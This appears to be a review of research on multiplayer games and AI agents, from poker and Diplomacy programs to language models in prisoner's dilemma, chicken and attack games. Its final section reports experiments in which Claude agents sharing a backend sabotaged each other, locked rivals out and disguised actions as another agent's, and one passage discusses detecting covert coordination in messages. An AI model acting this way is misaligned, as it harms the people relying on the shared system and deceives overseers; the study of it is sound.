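Thirteen professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, played a total of 10,000 hands, five at a time, against one copy of Pluribus. After a correction for luck, Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate, but the standard error was 2.5. The result is statistically significant in their one-sided test, but a two-sided 95% confidence interval would just include zero. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000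 hands against five copies of the program, and the copies won an average of 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

### An exact equilibrium for three players

Nobody knows how close Pluribus came to an equilibrium. In *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game*, Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales (2018) used three-player Kuhn poker, a game small enough to avoid this uncertainty. The deck has four cards, each player gets one, and there is a single round of betting with a fixed bet of one chip. Good play still involves bluffing, because nobody would call a player who bet only with an ace.

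This game has infinitely many equilibria, so the researchers chose an equilibrium strategy with the best worst-case payoff if the other two players also use strategies from the known family of equilibria. They matched it against ten programs from a class project, which used methods ranging from hand-written rules to neural networks. The equilibrium strategy finished first with about 281,000 chips, compared with 254,000 for the runner-up.

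The opponents were uneven, and one of them accounted for about 60% of the chips lost. The result therefore shows that an equilibrium strategy can profit from weak players without falling behind the stronger ones, but not what would happen if two strong players set out to hurt the third. Ganzfried and colleagues also warn that a single game may not be representative. They cite work in which counterfactual regret minimisation came very close to an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker but failed to reach one in a different small poker game.

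Computing such equilibria has since become easier. *Quadratic Programming Approach for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes a method that solves three-player Kuhn poker almost exactly in under 2.5 seconds. However, a faster solver doesn't help a player decide which equilibrium to use.

Poker may be unusually easy in this respect, because its players have little to gain from alliances. Helping another player usually means giving up chips, and players can't easily tell when help would be useful without seeing the other player's cards. The Pluribus experiments also left little room for collusion. The professionals played under aliases, did not know who else was taking part, and competed with each other for shares of $50,000. The copies of Pluribus had no information about who their opponents were, so they could not deliberately team up either.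 The experiments therefore tested Pluribus against skilled individuals but not against a coalition.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, alliances are almost essential. Seven players fight over a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and the first to control 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must form alliances through their moves.

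If nobody wins, researchers usually divide one point among the surviving players in proportion to the squares of their supply centres. Three survivors with 17, 10 and 7 centres would get 66%, 23% and 11% of the point. Seven equally strong players would average 14.3% each.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, so DORA considers only a small set of promising ones. It looks for an approximate equilibrium among them, using its estimates of how good the resulting positions are, and then uses the result to improve those estimates.

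The researchers first tested DORA on a two-player version, France against Austria. In 26 games against top human players, it won all 13 as Austria and scored 73% as France, the much harder side. Its overall score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. But another program trained specifically to beat DORA won about 86% of their games, which shows that DORA's strategy was still far from an equilibrium. Even in a two-player zero-sum game, a program can beat top human players and still lack the protection of a minimax strategy.

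In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues placed one copy of a program among six copies of another. DipNet and SearchBot are earlier programs that learned from human games. The "human-start program" was trained similarly to DORA, but it began from human games and continued to draw its candidate moves from them.

| Lone program | Its six opponents | Score of the lone program |
|---|---|---|
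| DORA | DipNet | 22.8% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-start program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start program | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start program | 2.2% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

DORA beat the weaker DipNet but fell below an even share among SearchBots, and SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. The lone program usually lost, whereas if only skill decided these games, one program in each pair should do well both alone and in the majority.

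The clearest evidence comes from the two runs of DORA, which differed only in the random numbers used in training. They should have been about equally skilled, yet each scored well below 14.3% when it played alone against copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues think that the runs had settled on different equilibria. Two players who want to attack a third must agree on which of them attacks and which supports. Either arrangement works if both expect it, but a newcomer that expects the other arrangement will send useless orders. The two robots in the corridor have the same problem, but here it arises many times in every game. Two runs are a small sample, but the same pattern appears between DORA and the human-start program.

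SearchBot had avoided the problem by starting from human play. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, first trained a network to imitate players in about 46,000 games from a Diplomacy website. On each turn, SearchBot uses regret matching to look for an equilibrium among the likely moves, assuming that everyone will play like the imitation network after that turn. It scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on the website, mostly against people. Two of the world's best players looked for weaknesses by playing repeatedly against six copies of it, and averaged only 5.7%.

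A company that tests its agents only against copies of themselves could therefore get a very misleading result.

### Staying close to human conventions

Starting from human games doesn't fully solve the problem, because further self-play can gradually move a program away from human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this happened with DORA's training method even when it began from human play. The paper notes that self-play has worked in highly adversarial games such as six-player poker, but argues that in games involving cooperation, even unlimited computing power would not guarantee good results with people, who may use only a few of the many possible conventions. For example, a program that learned to communicate only with copies of itself would almost certainly not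 end up speaking English.

Their solution was a program called Diplodocus, which loses points for departing from human play. Let τ be the probabilities with which a person would choose each action, as estimated by an imitation network, and π the program's own probabilities. The program maximises

expected score − λ × D(π, τ),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π is from τ, and λ determines how much that distance matters. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the best probability of choosing an action *a* is proportional to

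τ(*a*) × exp(*v*(*a*)/λ),

where *v*(*a*) is the expected score from that action.

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B would raise the expected score by 2 percentage points. If λ is 0.1, the program chooses B 12% of the time. If λ is 0.01, it chooses B 45% of the time, and if λ is 0.001, it almost always chooses B. A small λ lets the program abandon a human habit when another action is clearly better, but keep it when the two are about equally good. Many conventions concern actions that are about equally good, since it often doesn't matter which player attacks and which supports as long as both expect the same thing.

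Diplodocus also treats λ as a hidden type. When it plans a move, it assumes each player's λ was drawn at random, so some players follow human habits closely and others mainly pursue points. It plays with a low λ itself but assumes the other players don't know this.

In a tournament of 200 games, each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. The 62 human participants ranged from beginners to experts. The programs were DORA, two versions of Diplodocus, and a program trained to find the best reply to the imitation network. The ranking covers the 43 participants who played at least five games, including the four programs.

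| Program | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 3 |
| Best reply to imitated humans | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

Each program played 50 games, and the standard errors were 3 to 4 points. The researchers accept that these results are too imprecise to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than the best-reply program. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and all of them picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest. All three also named a version of it as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

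Cicero, another program from 2022, combined a language model with strategic planning. According to *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), it was the first program to reach human level in the full game of Diplomacy, where players negotiate by private message.

### Adding a shared interest

Poker and standard Diplomacy are both zero-sum games, so existing results show what changes when there are more than two players, but not what programs do when everyone could gain at once.

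Mukobi and colleagues changed the rules of Diplomacy to make it a non-zero-sum game. Every winter, each player gets one point for each supply centre it controls beyond the number of its military units. A player with five centres and one unit, for example, gets four points. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and players try to collect as many points as they can, regardless of how many the others have. All seven players gain if they all disarm, but a player without an army is easy to attack.

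Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified map with at least six players, everyone disarming in the first year is an equilibrium if the game is long enough for the others to punish an attacker. Waiting until the last year to disarm is also an equilibrium, but it is worse for everyone. Early disarmament is harder to sustain because it relies on several players rearming together to punish any attacker. On another map, where two players want the same neutral province, one efficient equilibrium gives it to the first player and another gives it to the second, much as in the game of chicken.

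Mukobi and colleagues tested the new rules with language models that were given instructions but not specially trained for the game. When GPT-4 played all seven roles, it mostly disarmed and got the highest scores of any model tested. Claude 2.0 also did better than random moves, but many of the other models did not. The models captured far fewer centres from each other than under the standard rules. The change in payoffs should reduce captures, but the new instructions also explained that points come from having fewer units, so the wording may account for some of the drop.

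The peace was fragile, and a single exploiter could profit at the other players' expense. The researchers built one that behaved like GPT-4 until the other players had ten or fewer units between them or three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained to conquer territory, and near the end it disarmed to collect points. The language models often left their centres undefended and kept treating the exploiter as peaceful long after it had attacked. All these models are from 2023, and each condition had only five games, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the experiment shows that high scores among copies of one model are weak evidence of an ability to sustain cooperation, because the models cooperated without being able to punish anyone who stopped.

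### Negotiating over private values

In Welfare Diplomacy, everyone knows what the other players want. Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models*, studied Deal or No Deal, a two-player game with shared interests and private payoffs. The players have up to ten turns to divide five to seven items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Each player values the whole pool at 10 points but doesn't know what the individual items are worth to the other.

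Suppose the pool contains one book, two hats and three balls. The first player values the book at 4, each hat at 3 and the balls at nothing. The second values the book at 1, each ball at 3 and the hats at nothing. If the first takes the book and the hats, it gets 10 points and the second gets 9. If they swap, the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. They therefore have a strong common interest in finding out who wants what, but either might gain by exaggerating how much it values the book.

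Li and colleagues built negotiators that search ahead like a chess program. The value of a future offer depends on preferences hidden from the program, so a neural network estimates the other player's preferences from the offers so far, and the search simulates many possible continuations using different estimates. During training, the researchers built a population of strategies by repeatedly adding one that does well against a mixture of the existing ones. They tried many rules for choosing the mixture, including some based on the Nash bargaining solution.

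The researchers chose four programs from over 100 candidates: two that were good at winning points from other programs, one that produced the highest combined payoff, and one that produced the most equal payoffs. When the last two searched ahead, they looked for moves that raised the product of both players' payoffs. A fifth program learned by ordinary self-play, without search. People then negotiated with the programs for real money in 547 games.

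| Program | Person's average payoff | Program's average payoff | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |

Pairs of people averaged 6.93 each, and only the fair program reached a comparable combined result. The two competitive programs had the lowest payoffs of the five, even though the researchers had selected them for winning points. About 4% of negotiations with programs ended without a deal, compared with one of the 483 negotiations between people.

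Ordinary self-play did better here than in seven-player Diplomacy, and its program had the highest payoff of the five. The margins of error overlap, so its lead over the cooperative and fair programs may be due to chance. If the lead is real, a selfish owner would prefer it to the fair program, which is best for the two sides together but gives most of the benefit to the other side. However, the product of the two sides' payoffs was 38.1 when the self-play program negotiated with people and only 23.5 among programs, or about 4.8 points each if they share equally. Two owners who each chose it for its results with people could both do worse than they expected when their agents negotiated with each other.

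Li and colleagues also tested their training method on a version of Colored Trails, a trading game with three players, partly shared interests and hidden information. The players need chips of particular colours to move towards a flag. Each step closer is worth 25 points and each unused chip 10, so a chip of little use to one player may be valuable to another. Two proposers each make an offer to a third player without seeing the other proposer's chips, and the third player accepts one offer or neither. Training with a Nash bargaining rule brought the programs closest to outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse, and five of the six best rules were based on bargaining. No people took part, and trade ended after one round of offers, so the players could not build a reputation or punish a bad deal.

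## Language models playing small games

A language model can play a game that nobody trained it to play. An experimenter describes the rules and payoffs in a prompt, asks for a move and, if the game has several rounds, adds each result to the next prompt. These experiments are cheap to run, but the model's moves may not be aimed at earning points.

### Differences between models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison so far. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials that cost about $1,950. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Sixteen models, most of them cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and simple programs such as tit-for-tat, five times per combination. The other nine, which were more expensive, played only the simple programs,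 once per combination.

Affonso measured cooperation in ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public-goods games. Four models show the range:

| Model | Cooperation overall | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 54.1% | 0% |
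| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating in the last round, when the opponent could no longer respond. This fits Kreps and colleagues' account of reputation in games of known length. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of its last rounds, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. Affonso suggests it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may not reason backwards from the end of the game.

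The models resembled each other more in competitive games such as auctions, where their scores on an index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso infers that all models learn strategic reasoning from similar text, while each developer's later training determines how cooperative they are. This is plausible, but the models are less alike than the paper's title suggests, since their scores for strategic depth, which includes guessing what others will guess, ranged from 0.54 to 0.90.

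The models' cooperation rates also differ partly because they faced different opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 32 percentage points more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but its opponents had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If both had faced equal numbers of cooperative and uncooperative moves and responded to each as before, Opus would have cooperated about 49% of the time and Haiku 37%, a gap of 12 points. This correction may be too large, because Opus's own behavior probably led to some of its opponents' cooperation. GPT-5 Nano's result hardly depends on its opponents, since it defected even against those that had just cooperated.

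Cooperation also changed greatly between generations. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The larger models don't follow these trends as clearly. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, not much less than GPT-4.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7%, much less than Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso warns that a company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but by his own figures defection would less than double, from about 50% to 94%. An upgrade can still turn a cooperative agent into an uncooperative one, and the usual tests of ability would not reveal this.

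The 38 games included chicken with ordinary and with high stakes. Affonso reports a single index of risk-taking, based on how often a model went straight. It was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models, so most models seem to have swerved more than nine times out of ten. He doesn't report results for the two versions separately, so we can't tell from the index whether a worse crash makes models more careful. The models also played a signalling game and a cheap-talk game, but he gives no separate results for them.

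Models that nearly always swerve rarely crash, but a less capable opponent can easily exploit them. In the memory game, where two full jobs crash the machine, going straight is the better choice if the other agent swerves more than two thirds of the time. If most of these models behaved in that game as they did in this one, a script that always demands the full amount of memory would do well against them, even without a visible commitment.

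### Telling a model that its opponent is similar

Whether an agent should cooperate with a near-copy of itself depends on whether it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this question. The prompt stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was to the model's own (60%, for example), that each agent wanted to maximise its own points, and that both agents had the same information. Each model then gave the probability with which it would choose each action, and the researchers collected ten answers per condition.

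In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player that defects alone gets 3 and the other gets 0. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, eight of the nine models almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, mixed the two actions whatever the similarity score. Six of the other eight always defected at 0% similarity and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but not at all above that.

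A calculation explains most of this. Suppose both agents intend to defect and one considers cooperating instead. If the other makes the same change with probability *b* and otherwise still defects, the first agent's expected payoff is 2*b* from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it should cooperate if *b* is above ½. Under the same assumption, the threshold in the shared queue is also ½. It would be ¾ if an agent that failed to match always did the opposite.

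Kundu and colleagues checked the explanation by changing the payoffs. They gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated. Cooperating then has the higher expected payoff if 5*b* is above 1, so the threshold falls to 20%. In this version and one with a still larger bonus, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 almost always cooperated once similarity reached 10–30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at one half, and made no clear difference to the models' choices. When the researchers let Gemini reason for longer, its switch from defection to cooperation became sharper, as the calculation implies. These results are some of the best signs in any of the experiments that models respond to the payoffs.

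Their version of chicken gives each player 0 if both swerve, −1 for swerving alone, 1 for going straight alone and −10 for a crash. In the mixed equilibrium each player swerves 90% of the time, and most models gave a probability close to this when the prompt did not mention similarity. The models only stated this probability, and a model that can calculate the equilibrium may be poor at swerving at that rate when it plays.

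Most of the models swerved more often when given almost any similarity score, and they usually swerved every time. Kundu and colleagues propose an equilibrium concept under which agents that are 50% similar should go straight about 3% of the time and agents that are 90% similar about 0.5% of the time, so always swerving is slightly too cautious. Claude Haiku 4.5 continued to swerve between 70% and 90% of the time at similarities below 80%.

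At 0% similarity, Gemma never swerved and Gemini's swerve rate dropped to 70%. The reasoning was that a completely different opponent would do the opposite, so it was safe to go straight. But zero similarity could also mean that the two choices are unrelated. Two copies of Gemma that received this score would both go straight and crash, because they would reason the same way.

Cooperation was much harder to achieve with three players. In the public-goods game, each player could keep one unit or contribute it, and the experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and divided the result equally. Only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. DeepSeek contributed at most 42% of the time, Gemma contributed only at 100% similarity and then at most 42% of the time, and Claude never contributed.

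The models contributed less than the theory predicts. A player that contributes gets back 0.5 from its own unit and can expect another 0.5*b* from each of the other two players, for a total of 0.5 + *b*, compared with 1 if nobody contributes. The threshold is therefore still one half, as Kundu and colleagues derive. They also point out that if each of the other players is 50% similar, both will follow a player's lead only 25% of the time, but this doesn't explain the low contributions, because a contribution from just one of them also helps. Perhaps the models contributed less because they treated anything short of full cooperation as a failure.

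The models also often failed to ignore similarity scores based on irrelevant comparisons. Gemini and Claude cooperated much as before when the prompt stated that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored such scores, but sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. An agent that could invent a similarity score could therefore persuade some models to cooperate and then defect against them.

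Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores by comparing the models' answers to sets of questions, then let the models play each other. With scores from moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores from very hard exam questions, on which their answers often differed, they achieved almost none. When the models judged similarity themselves after reading each other's answers and explanations, they usually gave high scores, even on the exam questions.

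### Attack or wait

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) uses a game that resembles Salib and Goldstein's model of humanity and an AGI. In each period, every agent either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numerical payoffs. Attacking alone is best, followed by peace, then mutual attack, then being attacked while doing nothing. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, a Claude Sonnet model and a Gemini model each played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320 games. Games lasted at most ten periods, but the agents were told this in only one version.

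| Version | Games with an attack | Average number of peaceful periods before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents, known length | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents with messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

When the length was known, every game ended in an attack, as theory predicts. But an agent that reasoned backwards all the way would attack in the first period, and these agents waited 1.7 periods on average.

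Chupilkin sees the higher figure for three agents as support for the view that a world with several great powers is less stable than one with two. Some of the increase comes simply from having another agent that might attack. If every agent attacked independently with the same probability in both settings, a rate of 65% with two agents would become 79% with three. The models differ in how readily they attack, which makes this effect smaller, so their behaviour may also have changed. The agents' written reasoning also referred more often to vulnerability and striking first.

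Allowing messages cut the share of games with an attack by 22.5 percentage points, which Chupilkin attributes to signalling and reciprocity. The timing makes this doubtful, because agents could read each other's messages only from the second period on, and almost all attacks, with or without messages, came in the first. The agents were therefore already attacking less before they had read any messages. They may have expected that talking later would help, or the mention of messages may have made the situation sound friendlier.

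This game can't test brinkmanship because it has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, not of chicken. Chupilkin cites other work on language models in war games, which often finds that they escalate readily, with large differences between models.

### Two experiments on messages

Two papers from autumn 2026 studied the effects of messages in the same four types of game and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, chicken (called "snowdrift"), the assurance game ("stag hunt") and "harmony", in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) found that messages make behaviour much steadier. *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) found that messages change the results without a predictable pattern.

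| | Lorè and colleagues | Buscemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, all small | GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 |
| Number of games | 19,200, each with ten rounds | 26,880, with one round or ten |
| Description of the agents | None, but six different settings | "Cooperative" or "selfish" |
| Messages | One sentence from each agent, at the same time | Free text or ten numbers, one agent after the other |
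| Did agents know the length? | No | Yes |
| Main measure | How often an agent changed its action | How often it cooperated, in the last round if there were ten |

In Lorè and colleagues' experiment, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Across the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, messages clearly made play steadier in 71 and less steady in five. All five had a social or team setting.

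The figure of 63.8% is strangely high, because an agent that chose at random, with fixed probabilities and ignoring past rounds, would change its action at most half the time. Qwen and Granite instead alternated almost mechanically. In chicken, both Qwen agents switched every round in 583 of 600 games, usually in step, so they both swerved in one round and both went straight in the next. With the payoffs used here, this earned each agent 1.5 points per round, half what it would have earned if both had always swerved.

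They also alternated in harmony, where there is never a reason to stop cooperating. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may avoid repeating their last answer. If so, much of the effect of messages came from correcting a fault of small models that has little to do with strategy. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 points in Gemma and 8.3 in Falcon, which alternated less.

The content of the messages mattered, at least for Qwen. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and changed only the latest message. Compared with no message, a real message from the partner lowered Qwen's expected switching by 13 points, while irrelevant text presented as the partner's raised it by 8. For Granite, the latest real message made almost no difference, even though messages had reduced its switching by 73.5 points over whole games. Earlier messages, or Granite's own statements of what it would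 do, may have had more influence.

Buscemi and colleagues found that the effect of message type differed between models. When two "selfish" DeepSeek agents played the prisoner's dilemma once, they cooperated more than half the time if they exchanged numbers but 33% of the time if they wrote in English. Two selfish GPT-4o agents cooperated more in English than with numbers. Two selfish Claude Haiku agents cooperated 2% of the time in English and 53% after exchanging numbers that had no agreed meaning. In single games of chicken, no type of message had a noticeable effect on GPT-4o.

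The two sets of results are compatible in part, because an agent that always defects is as steady as one that always cooperates. But Lorè and colleagues also found that messages made the cooperative action 18 to 23 points more common, depending on the game, while Buscemi and colleagues found no such general rise. The assigned personalities are one likely reason for this difference. An agent without one may tend to write about mutual benefit, while a selfish one may say that it will look after itself. Lorè and colleagues' replays show that the content of a message can affect what an agent does. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a self-interested message made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch when its partner had just cooperated, and 24 points less likely to switch when its partner had just defected.

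The known length also matters because it removes any reason to cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma. A direct comparison would give all eight models the same prompts and record both measures. Buscemi and colleagues' ten-round games should already contain enough data to calculate how often each agent switched.

Less cooperation can also be a sign that communication worked. In Buscemi and colleagues' experiment, each agent's personality was a hidden type, unknown to its partner. In their assurance game, an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 and one that plays safe gets at least 2, so a cooperative agent that discovers its partner is selfish should play safe. When one cooperative and one selfish Mistral agent played this game once, about half of all choices were cooperative under most conditions, but only 27% were when the agents could write in English. For DeepSeek, the share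 of cooperative choices fell from over 81% to 37%. If the cooperative agents were responding to what their partners revealed, the messages helped them avoid the worst payoff. In ten-round games, where an agent's choices can also reveal its type, GPT-4o's mixed pairs cooperated more with English than with any other kind of message.

Even numbers without an agreed meaning carried some information. Agents often repeated figures from the payoff table, such as 5 in the harmony game and 3 in chicken. In 21 of 60 testable combinations of model, game and personalities, the receiver's action in one-round games was related to the numbers it received. When a computer supplied random numbers instead, the action was not related to them in any of 53 combinations.

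The relation was just as common, in 23 of 57 combinations, even when the agents had been told only to produce random numbers. An agent may therefore reveal something about its next move without trying to communicate. But the second agent saw the first one's numbers before writing its own, so some of the relation may reflect the first agent's own earlier message. Buscemi and colleagues recommend checking messages for departures from randomness when looking for secret coordination, because these departures appeared in all four models while the effects on behaviour did not.

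### Familiar games and other explanations

Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many textbooks, so a model may recognise a game and repeat the standard answer. Affonso called the options by neutral letters such as J and F, and Lorè and colleagues left out the games' names and placed them in settings from business to international relations, but the games' structure was still visible. When Kundu and colleagues gave models a ranking of outcomes instead of numbers, the models filled in numbers in their written reasoning, usually those of the standard prisoner's dilemma.

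Changing the payoffs is a better test. A model that had only memorised "defect in the prisoner's dilemma" would not have started to cooperate at a lower similarity when cooperation became more valuable. A model may have learned the method of calculation from textbooks, as most people who use it do, but its ability to apply the method to new numbers is what matters for prediction. Some models in this experiment did apply it to new numbers, while GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout.

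Prompt wording is a more serious problem. Kundu and colleagues rewrote their prompt to describe agents as, for example, 20% "different" instead of 80% "similar". Although the information was the same, Claude always defected, Gemma cooperated only when the difference was 0%, and Gemini hardly changed. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goals but did not do so on a large scale, so his ranking of models may hold only for his prompts.

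An assigned personality can override the payoffs. Selfish Mistral agents almost never cooperated in any of Buscemi and colleagues' four games. In chicken, this led two of them to crash and get 0 each, although either could have had 1 by swerving. In harmony, they refused to cooperate even though cooperating would have earned them more whatever the other did. "Selfish" apparently made Mistral act like an unpleasant character rather than a player who wants points. A game theorist relying on the prompt's payoffs would therefore predict the wrong action even in harmony, where the theory is simplest.

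The text that models write before choosing gives some evidence of their motives. Kundu and colleagues had another model sort these explanations into 17 categories. The agent's own payoff was a prominent reason throughout, while the players' total payoff was rarely given as one. As similarity rose, the models argued more often that similar agents would reach the same decision, doing so in up to 96% of explanations. This suggests that the models cooperated because they expected to gain from it. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 likewise wrote about trust and reputation until the ninth round and about defection in the tenth.

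However, such explanations don't reliably predict the model's choice. At 50% similarity, Kimi K2.6 calculated in two runs that cooperating and defecting were equally good, then cooperated in one and defected in the other. When told that its opponent was 80% similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes argued that both agents would see the advantage of cooperating and sometimes that both would see the advantage of defecting. An explanation may also leave out what actually determined the choice.

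Lorè and colleagues changed a model's internal calculations rather than relying on explanations. They identified a component that distinguishes messages about mutual benefit from self-interested ones and removed it while Qwen was choosing its actions in the prisoner's dilemma. Qwen's rate of switching actions rose from 6% to 70%, which shows that its steady play depended on the component. They did not try removing a random component of the same size, so other kinds of damage might have had a similar effect.

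Most of the experiments have only two players, and those with more leave out much of what extra players can do. Chupilkin's three agents could not form alliances because they chose at the same time and could not make offers. In Kundu and colleagues' public-goods game, each agent had the same similarity score for both others, so it had no reason to favour either.

Many of the games also matched a model with itself. The Diplomacy programs showed how misleading that can be, and Affonso's results suggest the same. Most of the 16 models that played each other cooperated no more with other models than with copies of themselves, and many cooperated less.

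Private information has received the least attention. The payoffs were usually the same for both players and known to both, and sending a message never lowered a player's payoff. The bargaining models suggest a more direct test. An experimenter could privately tell one agent how much a crash would lower its payoff, let it give up some of its payoff to prove its strength, and vary the amount to see whether strong and weak agents behave differently when the theory predicts they should.

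## Simulated markets and shared computers

In the small games, the researchers wrote the payoffs into the prompt. In a simulated market or on a shared computer, an agent usually gets tools and an instruction such as "maximise profit", but no payoff table, so an observer has to infer the game from the agents' available actions and the goals they seem to pursue. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the widest set of such experiments, using the company's own Claude models.

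### Three agents and one backend

In one experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, in a different programming language. Each copy had its own virtual machine and could change a fourth one, which held the backend. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

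Every model quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged each other's work while protecting their own, and some disguised their actions as another agent's. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, in passivity if all but one gave up, and in a truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or reached no settlement. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models reached a settlement within two hours. Some Mythos runs ended in a truce after one agent had locked the others out and later let them back in.

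The conflict resembles chicken, because each agent wanted the others to give way and an endless fight would leave everyone with a broken backend. One Mythos Preview agent considered a lockout because it feared "an infinite deploy war that makes prod unusable" ("prod" is the version that customers use). Suppose an agent gets 10 if its language wins, 4 if it gives way and the fight ends, and 0 if the fight continues. Against one rival that gives way half the time, the agent gets 5 on average by continuing and 4 by giving way. Against two such rivals, it gets 2.5 on average by continuing, since both must give way for it to win. It gets 3 by giving way, because the fight then continues only if both rivals keep going. Adding a third agent should therefore make each agent more willing to give way.

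Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 rarely stopped. One explanation is that they gained nothing by giving way. An agent that cares only about its literal instruction is no better off with a working backend in the wrong language than with a broken one, so it isn't playing chicken. Anthropic similarly attributes the escalation to agents pursuing an instruction at the expense of its wider purpose.

Chicken also doesn't model the lockouts. A driver can refuse to swerve but can't disable the other car. These agents could remove each other's access, and an agent that held back risked losing its own. The runs that ended by force are closer to Chupilkin's game, in which the best outcome is being the only attacker and the worst is being attacked while doing nothing.

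### Opposed goals or mistaken beliefs

The instructions conflicted, but the agents also misjudged each other. Each treated the others as saboteurs, although they had started out following their instructions, as it had. In a hypergame, where players understand the same game differently, a mistake like this can alone cause a fight.

The instructions conflicted as much in Mythos 5's runs as in Opus 4.6's, yet the results were very different, which suggests that the agents' beliefs affected them. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting orders, apologised in notes left with the code, removed their hostile programs and asked a human to decide. But a model that understands other agents better may also be more willing to stop for unrelated reasons.

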